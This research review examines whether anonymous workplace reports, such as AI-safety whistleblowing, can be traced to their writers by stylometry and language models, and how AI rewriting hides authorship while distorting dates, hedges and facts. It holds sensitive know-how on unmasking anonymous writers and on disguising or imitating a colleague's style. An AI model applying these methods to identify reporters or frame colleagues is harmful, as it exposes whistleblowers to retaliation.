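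The tests with the most reliable answers use people who had put their names on their writing or profiles. The test using the Anthropic interviews comes closer to the situation of someone who wants to stay anonymous, but its answers are uncertain.

There appears to be no public test of language models on real incident reports, employee survey comments or workplace chat. Wen and colleagues mention anonymous employee platforms as a reason for their work, but their collections contain no texts from one. A company could run such a test privately by asking volunteers to write reports about an invented incident, then trying to match the reports to the volunteers' emails. This would cover the change of genre from email to report and the similarity between colleagues' writing, which the public experiments leave out.

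## Real attempts to unmask writers, and surveys of people who report

Researchers usually know who wrote each text in an experiment, but in a real attempt to unmask someone, often only the writer can confirm the answer. A writer who fears dismissal has good reason not to confirm it. The best-documented successes therefore involve people who could admit authorship without serious consequences, or who set the test themselves.

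### J. K. Rowling and the anonymous tip

In July 2013 the *Sunday Times* revealed that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. The newspaper had received an anonymous tip on Twitter and asked two academics to compare the writing. One of them, Patrick Juola, describes his method in *Rowling and "Galbraith"*. He split the novel into 11 sections and compared each with one novel by Rowling and one each by the crime writers Val McDermid, P. D. James and Ruth Rendell. He did this four times, using a different feature of the text each time. The table shows how many sections came closest to each author.

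| Feature | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Runs of four characters | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Rowling won only half of the 44 comparisons, and the character runs, which Juola considers a very accurate feature, favoured McDermid. But Rowling came first or second on all four features. Juola estimated that a random author would have about a 1 in 16 chance of finishing in the top half every time, if the four tests were independent. They probably weren't, since they all used the same text.

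Even if the figure of one in 16 is accepted, it gives a likelihood ratio of at most 16. If the tip had made Rowling an even bet, that ratio would raise the probability that she was the author to 94%. If she had been one of 10,000 equally likely novelists, it would have raised it to only about 0.16%. (Both starting points are invented.) The identification therefore depended mostly on the tip. Juola says that his analysis proved nothing and was at best "suggestive". It was enough for the newspaper to ask Rowling's agent whether she was the author, and a spokesman confirmed it within a day.

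The result also depended on the other candidates. The stylometry program stylo comes with a table of word frequencies that lets anyone repeat the attribution. *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same* (2024) criticises this table because the other authors in it are not modern and wrote in a different genre. A living novelist might therefore look like the best match merely because the alternatives are so unlike the book. Juola chose better candidates, who resembled Rowling in gender, dialect and period.

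According to a reader's comment below Juola's account, the leak began when a partner at Rowling's law firm broke confidentiality by telling his wife's best friend. Juola said at the time that whistleblowers were safe from this kind of analysis "for the moment" because nobody could check every potential author (James 2013, *The Authorship Algorithm*).

### Kelsey Piper's unpublished drafts

By 2026 a model could sometimes name an author without a hint or a list of candidates. In April the journalist Kelsey Piper described in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* how she gave her own unpublished writing to Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released. It named her from each of five texts: 125 words of a draft column about a Ukrainian television comedy, a pupil's progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written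 15 years earlier. ChatGPT identified her only from the film review and the essay.

Piper knew the right answers, but the model might have got her name from her account. To test this, she turned off its memory and used a private mode. She also tried the column through the interface that programmers use and got the same result. A friend repeated the tests on his own computer and got the same result too.

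It is harder to say how much the models relied on style. A draft political column greatly reduces the number of likely authors, and the application essay describes competitive debating, a subject Piper has written about. But she had never published a film review, and it seems unlikely that topic alone would identify her from five such different texts. She thinks the models detect tics too small for people to notice. Their explanations don't help settle the question, as she found them "often absolute nonsense". One of Claude's explanations was that the film she had reviewed was a famous favourite of effective altruists, whose movement she is associated with.

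One reader suggested that the model had learned from earlier posts that Piper plays this guessing game, and so guessed her name first. Piper's other tests only partly fit that theory. When she submitted a friend's messages from a private chat channel, Claude wrongly named Piper and another member of the channel. For other passages, it named other mutual friends. Piper thinks this happens because friends pick up each other's writing habits, though friends also talk about the same things. Claude identified none of the friends she tested who publish little under their own names.

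A second reader at first got the wrong names from Opus 4.7, then noticed that most of them came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's account settings. After the reader deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper. An investigator whose settings or earlier messages mention a suspect could get that suspect's name back in the same way.

Other writers also tried the test. The *Washington Post* columnist Megan McArdle found that Claude could name her from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel, and from even less of a eulogy for her mother. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes her account and calls people's word choice and sentence structure nearly as unique as fingerprints. A few columnists' results can't establish that, because they don't show how many other people write similarly enough for a model to confuse them. *Claude knows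 who you are* (Stevens, 2026) describes a case that is more worrying for ordinary bloggers. Stevens calls himself one of the internet's most minor personalities, and Claude said it didn't know who he was, yet it reliably identified him from his writing.

Piper also predicts that within a year or two a company will be able to paste a detailed anonymous Glassdoor review into a model and learn who wrote it. Her tests don't support such a broad prediction, given how the model did with her friends. In a November passage that Weinberg quotes, she wrote that the loss of anonymity was "still incomplete".

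### Vitalik Buterin's challenge

In July 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, challenged the public to find a document he had published under another name since 2020. He called the document moderately important and estimated that between 200 and 2,000 Ethereum documents mattered as much or more. Someone found it with an AI's help, and Buterin confirmed the answer.

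Buterin had tried to hide his style when he wrote the document in 2024. He wrote it in Chinese, had an open-weight model on his own computer translate it into English, and corrected the translation by hand. By his account, the AI had picked up on "intellectual habits and style of math and algorithm explanation", which the translation did not change. Those cues fall somewhere between style and content. The writer of the invented bio-misuse report insists on knowing whether a refusal came from the model or from the filter, a habit that would survive translation into any language.

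His diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on the AI's own explanation, and Piper's experience is a reason to distrust such explanations. The subject may have made the document much easier to identify, since few people can write about Ethereum's algorithms at that level. The searchers also knew that the document existed and that Buterin, who has a huge public record, had written it, so they only had to pick out the right text, whereas an employer with an anonymous report has to work out who wrote it. And because anyone could enter, one winner is weak evidence of how often such a search succeeds.

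### The Barclays chief executive and the anonymous letter

Unlike Rowling, Piper and Buterin, the writer of an anonymous letter that reached a Barclays board member on 21 June 2016 may have risked their job if identified. The letter criticised the bank's hiring of a particular employee and the way its chief executive, Jes Staley, had handled concerns about that person at a previous employer. The writer used the name "John Q. Public" and claimed to be a shareholder. Three days later a second letter, apparently from a group of Barclays employees, made similar allegations.

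According to the *Final Notice* (2018) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), Staley told the bank's security team on 28 June to find out who had written the first letter. Senior colleagues advised against it the next day, and he stopped. In July he misunderstood an update from the compliance department, concluded that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing, and told the security team he had clearance to resume.

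The security team asked twice for a copy of the letter but never received one, so it worked from the envelope. Contacts in the United States supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage. The team tried and failed to get video footage of the purchase, and told Staley on 3 August that it couldn't identify the writer. The notice doesn't describe any comparison of writing styles.

The letter's contents shaped Staley's idea of who had sent it. He believed the writer was a former colleague from the previous employer, and he understood the bank's whistleblowing policy to protect only Barclays employees, so he treated the writer as unprotected. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2018) faults him for overlooking the real possibility that employees had written both letters. It adds that exposing the first writer could have revealed who wrote the second letter, and Staley agreed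 that the policy might cover those writers.

The policy had a gap because it allowed the bank to identify and discipline an anonymous reporter whose allegations were false and malicious. In practice, Compliance made that decision, but Staley had already decided that the letter, which was partly about his own conduct, was malicious. A manager who reads a harsh safety report about their own project could easily reach the same view.

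Both regulators fined Staley. The case is good evidence that a senior person may have the motive to unmask a reporter and will use whatever evidence is available. It can't show how he would have used a language model, because useful ones didn't exist in 2016.

### Why successful cases are easier to find

None of these cases shows an employer using stylometry or a language model on a complaint, a leak or a survey comment. The style comparison in the Glassdoor case was Wang's simulation. An employer who used these tools would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of a case here is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

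The Barclays case became public only because the board learned of the search in early 2017, commissioned an investigation and informed the regulators. Staley had needed a security team, contacts abroad and several weeks of messages, all of which left evidence. Lermen and colleagues argue that pseudonymous accounts stayed safe for so long largely because unmasking them took skilled people too much time. Needing that much skilled work also made it harder to unmask someone in secret. A manager who pastes a report into a chatbot needs no help and may leave no record that a compliance team would think to check.

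After its whistleblowing case, Barclays had to report to its UK regulators each year on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, according to KYC360's *New lessons from the Barclays whistleblowing case*. These reports could include both failed and successful attempts, but only those the bank knew about.

People are also more likely to publicise self-tests that succeed. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) reproduces an April post in which Piper wrote that she has "secret AI benchmarks I only reveal when they fall". Earlier models had generally given her "flattering wrong answers", and few people would have read an article about those. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people test a model on their own writing and it recognises 50 of them. If 40% of those 50 post about it, and only 2% of the other 950 do, readers see 20 successes and 19 failures.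 The model would appear to succeed about half the time when its true rate is 5%.

The people who run such tests are unusual as well. Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, points out that the headlines come from famous people. Stevens shows that a writer can be identified without being famous, but he too had published under his own name. For an engineer who has published nothing, Piper's failed attempts with her friends are better evidence than these anecdotes. The anecdotes are almost no evidence of whether an employer with an archive of the engineer's email could identify them.

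Quiet retaliation also goes unrecorded, because an employee who misses a promotion may never learn that someone suspected them of writing a report. If the suspicion was wrong, nobody is likely to correct it. The public record therefore leaves out failed searches and false accusations, which probably makes style matching look more accurate than it is and retaliation look less common than it is.

### Whether staff believe a promise of anonymity

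A search for a whistleblower can discourage reporting even if it fails. New York's financial regulator, which also penalised Barclays, concluded that Staley had created an atmosphere in which employees "might doubt that it was safe" to raise concerns, according to City AM's *Barclays fined $15m by US authorities over whistleblower unmasking scandal*. The regulator was judging the likely effect and did not measure what staff believed or how many reports the bank lost.

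The evidence from AI companies is also limited. Employee comments in AIWI's survey give concrete examples of the fear of retaliation but can't show how common it is. Many signers of the 2024 open letter on AI risk withheld their names, which shows that they wanted anonymity but not that they trusted any particular channel to provide it.

Surveys can underestimate distrust, because people who doubt that a survey is anonymous are less likely to answer it. Suppose that 40 of 100 employees distrust their company's surveys. If 80% of the others respond but only 40% of the doubters do, the company receives 48 answers from people who trust its surveys and 16 from people who don't. Even if everyone answers honestly, measured distrust is 25% instead of 40%. Some doubters who respond will give a safe answer instead, which lowers the figure further. An outside body that staff trust more would probably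 get a truer figure, though its respondents may include too many people with a grievance.

Another weakness of asking people whether they would report a problem is that it measures intentions rather than behavior. A company could learn more by randomly promising anonymity to some staff and confidentiality to others, then comparing how many respond and how much checkable detail they give. Detail matters because a frightened reporter may still write but leave out the date, the checkpoint or their own role.

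Leaving out one's role can backfire. If "John Q. Public" was a Barclays employee, posing as a shareholder made the writer harder to find, but it also gave Staley his reason for thinking the whistleblowing policy didn't apply.

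## Tests of rewriting a report to hide its author

A reporter who fears a style match can disguise the text before sending it. Suppose the invented bio-misuse report begins, "The headline score was fine, whilst the detail was not." The writer could change this by hand to "The overall score looked good but the details did not," imitate a colleague's phrasing, or have software translate the sentence into German and back. A language model could reword the whole draft, or write a new report from bare notes ("score fine, 11 refusals from output filter") that contain none of the writer's own sentences.

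Rewriting, which researchers also call obfuscation or paraphrasing, has a long record of defeating programs that measure style, but it is much less effective against models that also use the content.

### Changing one's style by hand

*Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) starts from an imagined case similar to a hotline report. Alice posts an anonymous letter about abuses at her company, and her boss compares it with 6,500 words of writing by each of the company's roughly 100 employees. To test whether someone like Alice could protect herself, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 45 who followed the instructions.

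Each participant supplied at least 6,500 words of existing formal writing, such as essays and work reports. They then wrote about 500 words describing their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how to do it. Finally, they described their day in the style of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*. The task took about an hour and paid up to five dollars.

Three programs tried to identify the authors from lists of 5 to 40 people. One used nine simple measures, such as average sentence length. Another used writers' choices among synonyms. The strongest counted 557 features, including function words and punctuation. Accuracy reached 95% on ordinary writing but fell to roughly the level of guessing on the disguised passages, where only the 557-feature program did any better.

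This is a striking result for untrained people working quickly, but the experiment's design probably exaggerates it. No participant wrote an undisguised passage about their neighbourhood, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the change of topic and genre, which lowers accuracy even when writers aren't disguising their style. The programs also measured mainly style, so the experiment can't show whether a disguise would fool a manager who pays attention to what a report says.

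*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) repeated the earlier experiment. According to Wang's *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models* (2025), the replication confirmed that hiding one's style and imitating someone else's are both effective. In both experiments, people who tried to hide their style tended to use simpler words and shorter sentences.

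Disguising one's writing by hand takes effort, and software meant to help has not always made it easier. The program Anonymouth suggests edits that would bring a text closer to the average writer's habits. Wang reports that users struggled to follow these suggestions when the program tracked many features.

### Translating a text and back

Brennan and colleagues also used Google's and Microsoft's translation services to translate passages from English into German, Japanese or both, and then back. The programs' accuracy in identifying the writers dropped only slightly, and the translations often changed the meaning.

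Those services were much cruder than current ones. Wang cites a 2022 study in which a more modern translation system hid authors better than two leading rewriting programs and kept more of the meaning. Wang also imagines a sequel to the Glassdoor lawsuit. A simple program had ranked the reviewer first among 17 candidates. In the sequel, the reviewer uses offline software to translate the text into German and back before posting it. Only a handful of words change, but the program now ranks someone else first and the reviewer third.

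Third out of 17 is still high enough to attract attention if an employer looks into the top few names. In Vitalik Buterin's challenge, someone found his document even though a model had translated it from Chinese.

### Rewriting with a language model

Wang tested rewriting with three open-weight models small enough to run on a personal computer (8 to 9 billion parameters) and, for comparison, two large commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A simple request to write differently reduced the accuracy of attribution programs to close to chance, and the small models did this better than the large ones. Giving a model a persona or sample passages to imitate often made the disguise worse. The rewritten texts largely kept their meaning and read naturally.

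Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, used Llama 3.2, a model with only 3 billion parameters. The model reads five texts by the author and describes the author's habits of sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation, then rewrites a new text to avoid those habits. The researchers trained classifiers on the original writing of ten bloggers and nine people who post Google reviews, then tested the classifiers on rewritten texts.

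In the table below, attribution is a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. Similarity compares embeddings of the original and rewritten texts, and a score of 1 means the embeddings are identical.

| Rewriting method | Bloggers: attribution | Bloggers: similarity | Reviewers: attribution | Reviewers: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 1.00 | 77 | 1.00 |
| Plain paraphrase | 37 | 0.75 | 29 | 0.79 |
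| Neutral style, no profile of the author | 24 | 0.69 | 23 | 0.75 |
| Profile of the author | 26 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.71 |
| Profile of the author, different model (MiniCPM3-4B) | 49 | 0.82 | 48 | 0.89 |

Rewriting with a profile cut attribution by 61% for the bloggers and 73% for the reviewers. But asking for a neutral style worked about as well, so a reporter may gain little by describing their own writing habits to the model.

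In both collections, the versions that hid the author best were also the least similar to the original. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower attribution score may partly reflect lost content. In one of their examples, rewriting turned "an interesting article on human stupidity" into a piece about "human behavior patterns", which is harder to trace but has a different meaning.

The rewritten texts were fluent, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict a text more easily. Perplexity barely changed for the blogs (41 before rewriting and 42 after) and fell from 99 to 53 for the reviews. A method based on differential privacy hid the bloggers better, with an attribution score of 7, but its output was unreadable, with a perplexity of about 8,800.

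Zhang and Zhang used SALA, their method for measuring style, to guide the rewriting as well as to identify authors. SALA finds the features that identify a journalist and turns them into instructions for the rewrite. In the test where one journalist had written half of the articles, guided rewriting lowered SALA's score from 0.83 to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A plain paraphrase lowered it only to 0.76. In the search with no named suspect, the real author was among the top three names for 15.6% of the original articles, 3.5% of the paraphrases and 1.2% of the guided rewrites.

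The guided rewriting had an advantage in this test because it removed the same features that SALA then looked for. An investigator who measured something else might do better. Zhang and Zhang checked with embeddings that the meaning stayed largely the same, but they don't report the scores.

### Rewriting against models that read the whole text

The classifiers in these experiments learned from a limited set of known texts. Rewriting protects less well against current language models, which can also use information about a writer's field and opinions. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts from five of their collections, with instructions to make the style less identifiable but keep the content and meaning. It rewrote each text twice. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon itself then tried to name the authors from memory. The table gives the results for Opus 5.5, averaged over the two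 rewrites.

| Texts | Named correctly, original | Named correctly, rewritten | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six volunteers | 41.2% | 15.6% | 62% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Signed journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 29% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 19% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

Argon's results were similar, except that rewriting protected papers somewhat better against it (32% before and 25% after).

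Rewriting probably did so little to hide who wrote the papers because it left their methods, data and citations intact. A story's plot and themes may also identify its writer after rewording. Opus 5.5 rated the writers of 34 stories as very familiar. It named 32 of them from the originals and still named 27 or 28 from the rewrites.

A review usually contains less of the writer's own work than a paper does, so identifying the writer depends more on the wording. Rewriting would probably hide who wrote a general complaint about as well as it hides who wrote a review. For a detailed account of one evaluation, it would probably work about as poorly as it does for a paper.

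The 62% reduction for private reviews is encouraging, but it comes from only six writers. The researchers didn't rewrite the much larger collection of ICML reviews. They also didn't test the rewrites on Claude Fable 5.2, which identified more writers from the original reviews than Opus 5.5 did and would probably identify more from the rewrites too.

### Trying to undo the disguise

*Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (Nguyen, Hu and Le, 2025) studied what happens when one model disguises a text and another tries to restore the author's style. The texts were speeches by US presidents, posts from the question-and-answer site Quora and essays by ordinary people. The models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, are now well out of date.

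In a standalone test, o3-mini judged with 89% accuracy whether a text was by a given author. When it had to match original texts with versions that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten, its accuracy was 51% to 62%. The researchers then ran ten alternating steps. At each odd step a model imitated the author's original style, and at each even step a model disguised the text again. Imitation partly restored the style at first but recovered less with each round.

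An investigator who wanted to try to reverse a reporter's rewriting this way would first need a suspect, because the imitating model had samples of the author's writing to copy. A model told to make a report sound like the suspect would presumably do so whether or not that person wrote it, so a match would be very weak evidence.

The study's text scores are a weak guide to how well the rewriting preserved meaning. Nguyen and colleagues count low vocabulary overlap with the author's own texts as a success because it means the author is better hidden. Overlap was between 0.10 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the same reason, they count a large shift in perplexity as a success, and this ranged from 0.31 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.71 for o3-mini. No human readers assessed the texts. A commercial AI detector consistently rated the disguised versions as unlike human writing, and over repeated rounds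 the speeches drifted from subjects like elections and jobs towards generic, repetitive content.

### Writing a new report from notes

A model that works from bare notes can't copy the writer's punctuation or sentence structure, because the notes don't contain them. In principle, this should hide style better than rewording a draft. None of these studies tests this directly, but Desai and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from texts that people had apparently written with AI. The table shows how often Fable 5.2 named the right person for each label a commercial detector gave the texts.

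| Detector's label | Journal reviews | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 45% | 85% |
| Mixed | 24% | 41% |
| AI | 3.5% | 13% |

Having a model write the whole text may therefore protect the author much better than having it reword the author's draft. However, the reviewers who used AI were not a random sample. They may be less well known than those who wrote their own reviews, and few of their reviews cite the reviewer's own papers. In some cases the model may have come up with the criticisms as well as the wording, so the review would contain little of the reviewer's thinking. A reporter, by contrast, has to supply the facts, and the choice of facts is a content cue. The 13% for papers is based on only 30 texts, but it suggests that a model can sometimes identify the people behind a text even when AI appears to have written most of it.

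### Clues that survive rewriting

A faithful rewrite of the bio-misuse report would still mention the Tuesday, the second checkpoint and the eleven refusals. The protection it gives depends on how many possible authors those details leave.

Suppose the invented test from the company of 200 flags the true author 70% of the time without rewriting and 10% of the time with it, while the rate of false flags stays at 2%. The likelihood ratio of a flag then falls from 35 to 5. The table shows the probability that a flagged person is the author.

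| Equally likely candidates | Original report | Rewritten report |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15% | 2% |
| 3 | 95% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

After rewriting, the test would flag the author only one time in ten, which helps a lot if the author is one of 200 possible suspects. But each of the three colleagues who could have run the evaluation is a serious suspect even without a flag. If the report mentions a request for filter-off results that only one of them made last year, rewriting it would not hide that person. The reporter could delete the request, but deleting details also makes the report harder to check.

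A model asked to rewrite a report without changing its meaning will probably also keep the order of the argument and the objections the writer anticipates. A manager who has heard the same argument in a meeting may recognise it even when it is reworded.

Most of these experiments compare a rewritten text with the author's ordinary writing, so the rewriting model's style makes the two look different. An investigator who knows which tool the reporter used can put the candidates' known writing through it too. All the texts then share the tool's style, and any personal habits that survive the rewriting can still point to the author.

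Khan and colleagues approximated an investigator who adapts to rewriting by retraining their classifier on rewritten reviews. Retraining raised its attribution score from 21 to 35, which is less than half the score of 77 on the original texts but well above the roughly 11 expected from guessing among nine people. Rewriting still helps against an investigator who has adapted to it, but less than a test against one who hasn't would suggest.

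An investigator may not need to know in advance which tool reworded a report. Desai and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 recognised the wording as AI-written in 81% of a sample of texts in which a model had written up or edited a person's ideas. In a separate test, it named the right company for almost every text by a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and for 35% of texts by models from eight other developers, but it rarely named the exact model. The models had written those stories, news articles and opinion pieces themselves, so a reworded report would probably be harder to trace. But if an employer provides only one AI tool, that tool would be an obvious first guess.

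### Imitation and the risk to colleagues

Imitating someone else's writing hides the author by directing suspicion at that person, which Brennan and colleagues call "framing". Their participants imitated the style of a 2,500-word extract from Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, and the program most vulnerable to imitation attributed up to 67% of the results to McCarthy. His distinctive style is easier to imitate than most colleagues' styles, but the participants were amateurs who spent little time on the task, and an office worker may have years of a colleague's email to learn from.

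Language models could make imitation easier. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums each account used, but no samples of the users' writing. They asked it to write two comments in the style of each user, then gave the comments back to it and asked who had written them.

| Accounts | Number | Named from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the model, and identified from real comments | 166 | 45% |
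| Identified from real comments, but not familiar | 31 | 16% |
| Familiar, but not identified from real comments | 219 | 4% |
| Neither | 149 | 0% |

The people most at risk of imitation are therefore those a model already recognises, such as a safety researcher with a popular blog. An engineer who has published nothing is fairly safe from a model working from memory, but perhaps not from a colleague who gives the model the engineer's messages. Desai and colleagues cite older, more reassuring research on this risk, in which models such as GPT-4o struggled to copy ordinary people's styles from a few samples.

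The Reddit test has a weakness because the same model wrote and judged the imitations. It may have judged them by the features it had put in, and a human reader or another model might not have been fooled. But an employer who pastes a report into a chatbot could be relying on this kind of judgement.

A reporter who deliberately imitates a colleague's writing style could get that colleague fired. Someone with a grudge could also send a false report in a colleague's style. A style match is therefore weaker evidence of who wrote a report, because a close match may only mean that someone imitated the suspect well.

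Rewriting can also implicate someone else by accident. When Wang's imagined reviewer translated the text, the program attributed it to one of the other 16 candidates. If a reporter has Claude reword a report, the closest match in the company may be a colleague who uses Claude for all their email. A neutral style therefore may not be neutral within a particular team, although copying a known colleague is clearly more dangerous.

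### Company AI tools and models on one's own computer

Where a reporter rewrites the report can matter more than how well the rewriting hides their style. If an employer logs the use of its AI tools, the log may hold the original draft with the employee's account name and the time, which would be far stronger evidence than any style match. The employer could find the draft by searching the log for details that survive the rewriting, such as "eleven refusals". Even a log without any text could show who used the tool shortly before the hotline received the report.

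A tool may also give the model information about its user. The email address that appeared in an early run of Desai and colleagues' experiment came from the account used with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The reporter would have to check that the rewritten text contained no such information.

A personal account with a commercial AI service keeps the draft out of the employer's logs, but the provider may keep a copy. The employer would probably need a court order to get that copy, as Machine Zone did when it wanted Glassdoor's records.

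A model that runs offline on the reporter's personal computer avoids both problems. Results from Wang and from Khan and colleagues suggest that small models can hide style well from classifiers. There is less evidence that small models would work against the strongest language models, because Desai and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon, a commercial model, for rewriting. Copying internal material to a private computer may also break company rules or leave traces before the reporter sends anything.

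The choice of local model matters too. In Khan and colleagues' test, attribution scores for the same bloggers were 26 after rewriting by one small model and 49 after rewriting by the other. A reporter could hardly detect this difference by reading the output. The reporter could check by asking a leading commercial model to guess the author, but that would give the report to another company.

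## What rewriting does to the accuracy and credibility of a report

Hiding the author is useful only if an investigator can still check the report's claims. In the invented bio-misuse report, for example, the order of events matters. The summary was misleading if it went to leadership after the tester found that eleven refusals came from the output filter, but only out of date if it went before. Exact wording matters too, because the investigator can search the summary for "model refuses".

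The investigator also needs to know whether the writer saw, heard about or inferred each event, how sure the writer is, and how much harm could follow. A first-hand account of a filter failing on a released model is more urgent than a colleague's guess about an old checkpoint. Missing details matter less when the investigator can ask follow-up questions.

### Small changes that quality scores can miss

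Suppose a tester writes this report:

> On 14 May I ran the refusal test on version 4.2.1. It answered 11 of 40 questions that it should have refused. Someone may have turned the output filter off, but I haven't seen the logs.

A language model rewrites it to hide the tester's style:

> On 14 May, version 4.2 answered 11 of 40 questions that it should have refused, because someone had turned the output filter off.

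The rewrite is fluent and shorter, but it turns a guess into an accusation and drops the last digit of the version number. An investigator who tests version 4.2.0 may find nothing wrong, and one who opens the logs may find that the filter was on all along. The report would then look false, although the tester's observation was correct. Under a policy like the one at Barclays, the company might try to identify the tester. The rewrite also removes "I ran", so the investigator can't tell whether the writer saw the result or heard about it.

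Fluency and readability scores depend only on the new text, so they can't reflect any of these losses. Similarity scores compare the two versions, but one changed word has little effect on them. The embeddings of these two versions would probably be very close, because both describe the same failed test. BERTScore, another common measure, pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarity scores. If 29 of 30 words match perfectly and the last pair scores 0.8, the average is still 0.993. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee et al., 2025) found that BERTScore often rates financial texts as very similar even when their numbers differ in ways that change the meaning.

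Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, tested this weakness on sentences from Quebec's car insurance and road safety laws. Baral made 373 small edits that changed a sentence's legal effect, more than half of them by swapping "must" and "may". The test compares how far a score falls after such an edit with how far it falls for an unrelated sentence:

sensitivity = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated)

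For one version of BERTScore this is (1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193) = 0.022, so an edit that reverses the law moves the score only about 2% of the way towards the score of an unrelated sentence.

| Measure | Sensitivity to the edit |
|---|---|
| Seven embedding and BERTScore measures | 0.02–0.04 |
| Simple word overlap | 0.08 |
| A language model acting as judge | 0.37 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.67 |

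Two-way entailment did best. In this method, a program judges whether the new text follows from the original, which detects additions, and whether the original follows from the new text, which detects omissions. But Baral didn't test paraphrases that keep the meaning intact, so the program may react to some of those too. Its average score for sentences compared with themselves was only 0.78.

These results make the similarity scores in tests of rewriting less reassuring. A score of 0.7 or even 0.95 can't show whether the rewrite kept a date, a version number or a hedge such as "may".

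### How often models change a writer's certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often language models remove or add hedges when they paraphrase. They had five models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model then judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain. Its judgements correlated only moderately with the consensus of human annotators (0.47), but more closely than the average annotator's did (0.34).

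The paraphrases changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One radiologist had offered lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature of an X-ray, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

The radiology results are probably the better guide to safety reports, since radiology reports also describe what someone observed in a particular case. Larger models still changed the certainty of some radiology sentences, 27% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.4, though current models may do better.

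Models also did much better when given the whole findings section of a radiology report, changing the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences. The study didn't compare that result with human judgement. Even if each sentence has only a 3% chance of a change, independently of the others, a ten-sentence report has a 26% chance of at least one.

Instructions to a model only partly prevent it from changing how certain a text sounds. When the researchers told the models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 51% to 40%. With these instructions, the models lowered certainty about as often as they raised it, but an individual report can still lose an important hedge.

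Repeated rewriting can make more of a report's claims sound too certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A reporter who keeps asking for another version until the text sounds anonymous enough runs this risk.

### Broader claims, missing facts and invented details

Summaries can also broaden a claim. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and looked for three kinds of shift. A summary of the invented report might make these shifts by dropping the figures ("the model answers dangerous questions"), turning a past result into a present fact ("version 4.2 fails the refusal test"), or turning a description into advice ("the company should delay the launch").

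Peters and Chin-Yee found that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 broadened the conclusions of the texts they summarized in 26% to 73% of cases, while Claude models did so least often. The models' summaries of medical articles were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain a broad claim. Asking the models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved when asked. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified, and all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

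One study found that setting a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting made changes in certainty more common. The two studies used different models and measured different errors, so a reporter can't rely on this setting to prevent errors.

Even light editing can change a writer's meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's feedback on each. One student had argued that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America wasn't ready. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps".

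Even when asked for minimal edits, the models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns, whereas students revising their own essays changed the number very little. Fewer pronouns may help hide a writer's style, but an investigator needs the "I" in "I ran the test" to identify a first-hand account.

Omissions seem to be more common than inventions. In the hospital trial in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries of patients' records. They mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One physician noticed that a summary described a heart condition as moderate when a specialist had called it "severe". The tool used GPT-4 from March 2023 and could process only a few notes at once, so current tools probably omit less.

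Kahl and colleagues also cite *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025), which found that 47% of summaries lacked clinically relevant information, but that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

Only readers who know the original can notice what a rewrite leaves out. An investigator can check an invented figure against a log, but has no reason to look for a fact that the report never mentions.

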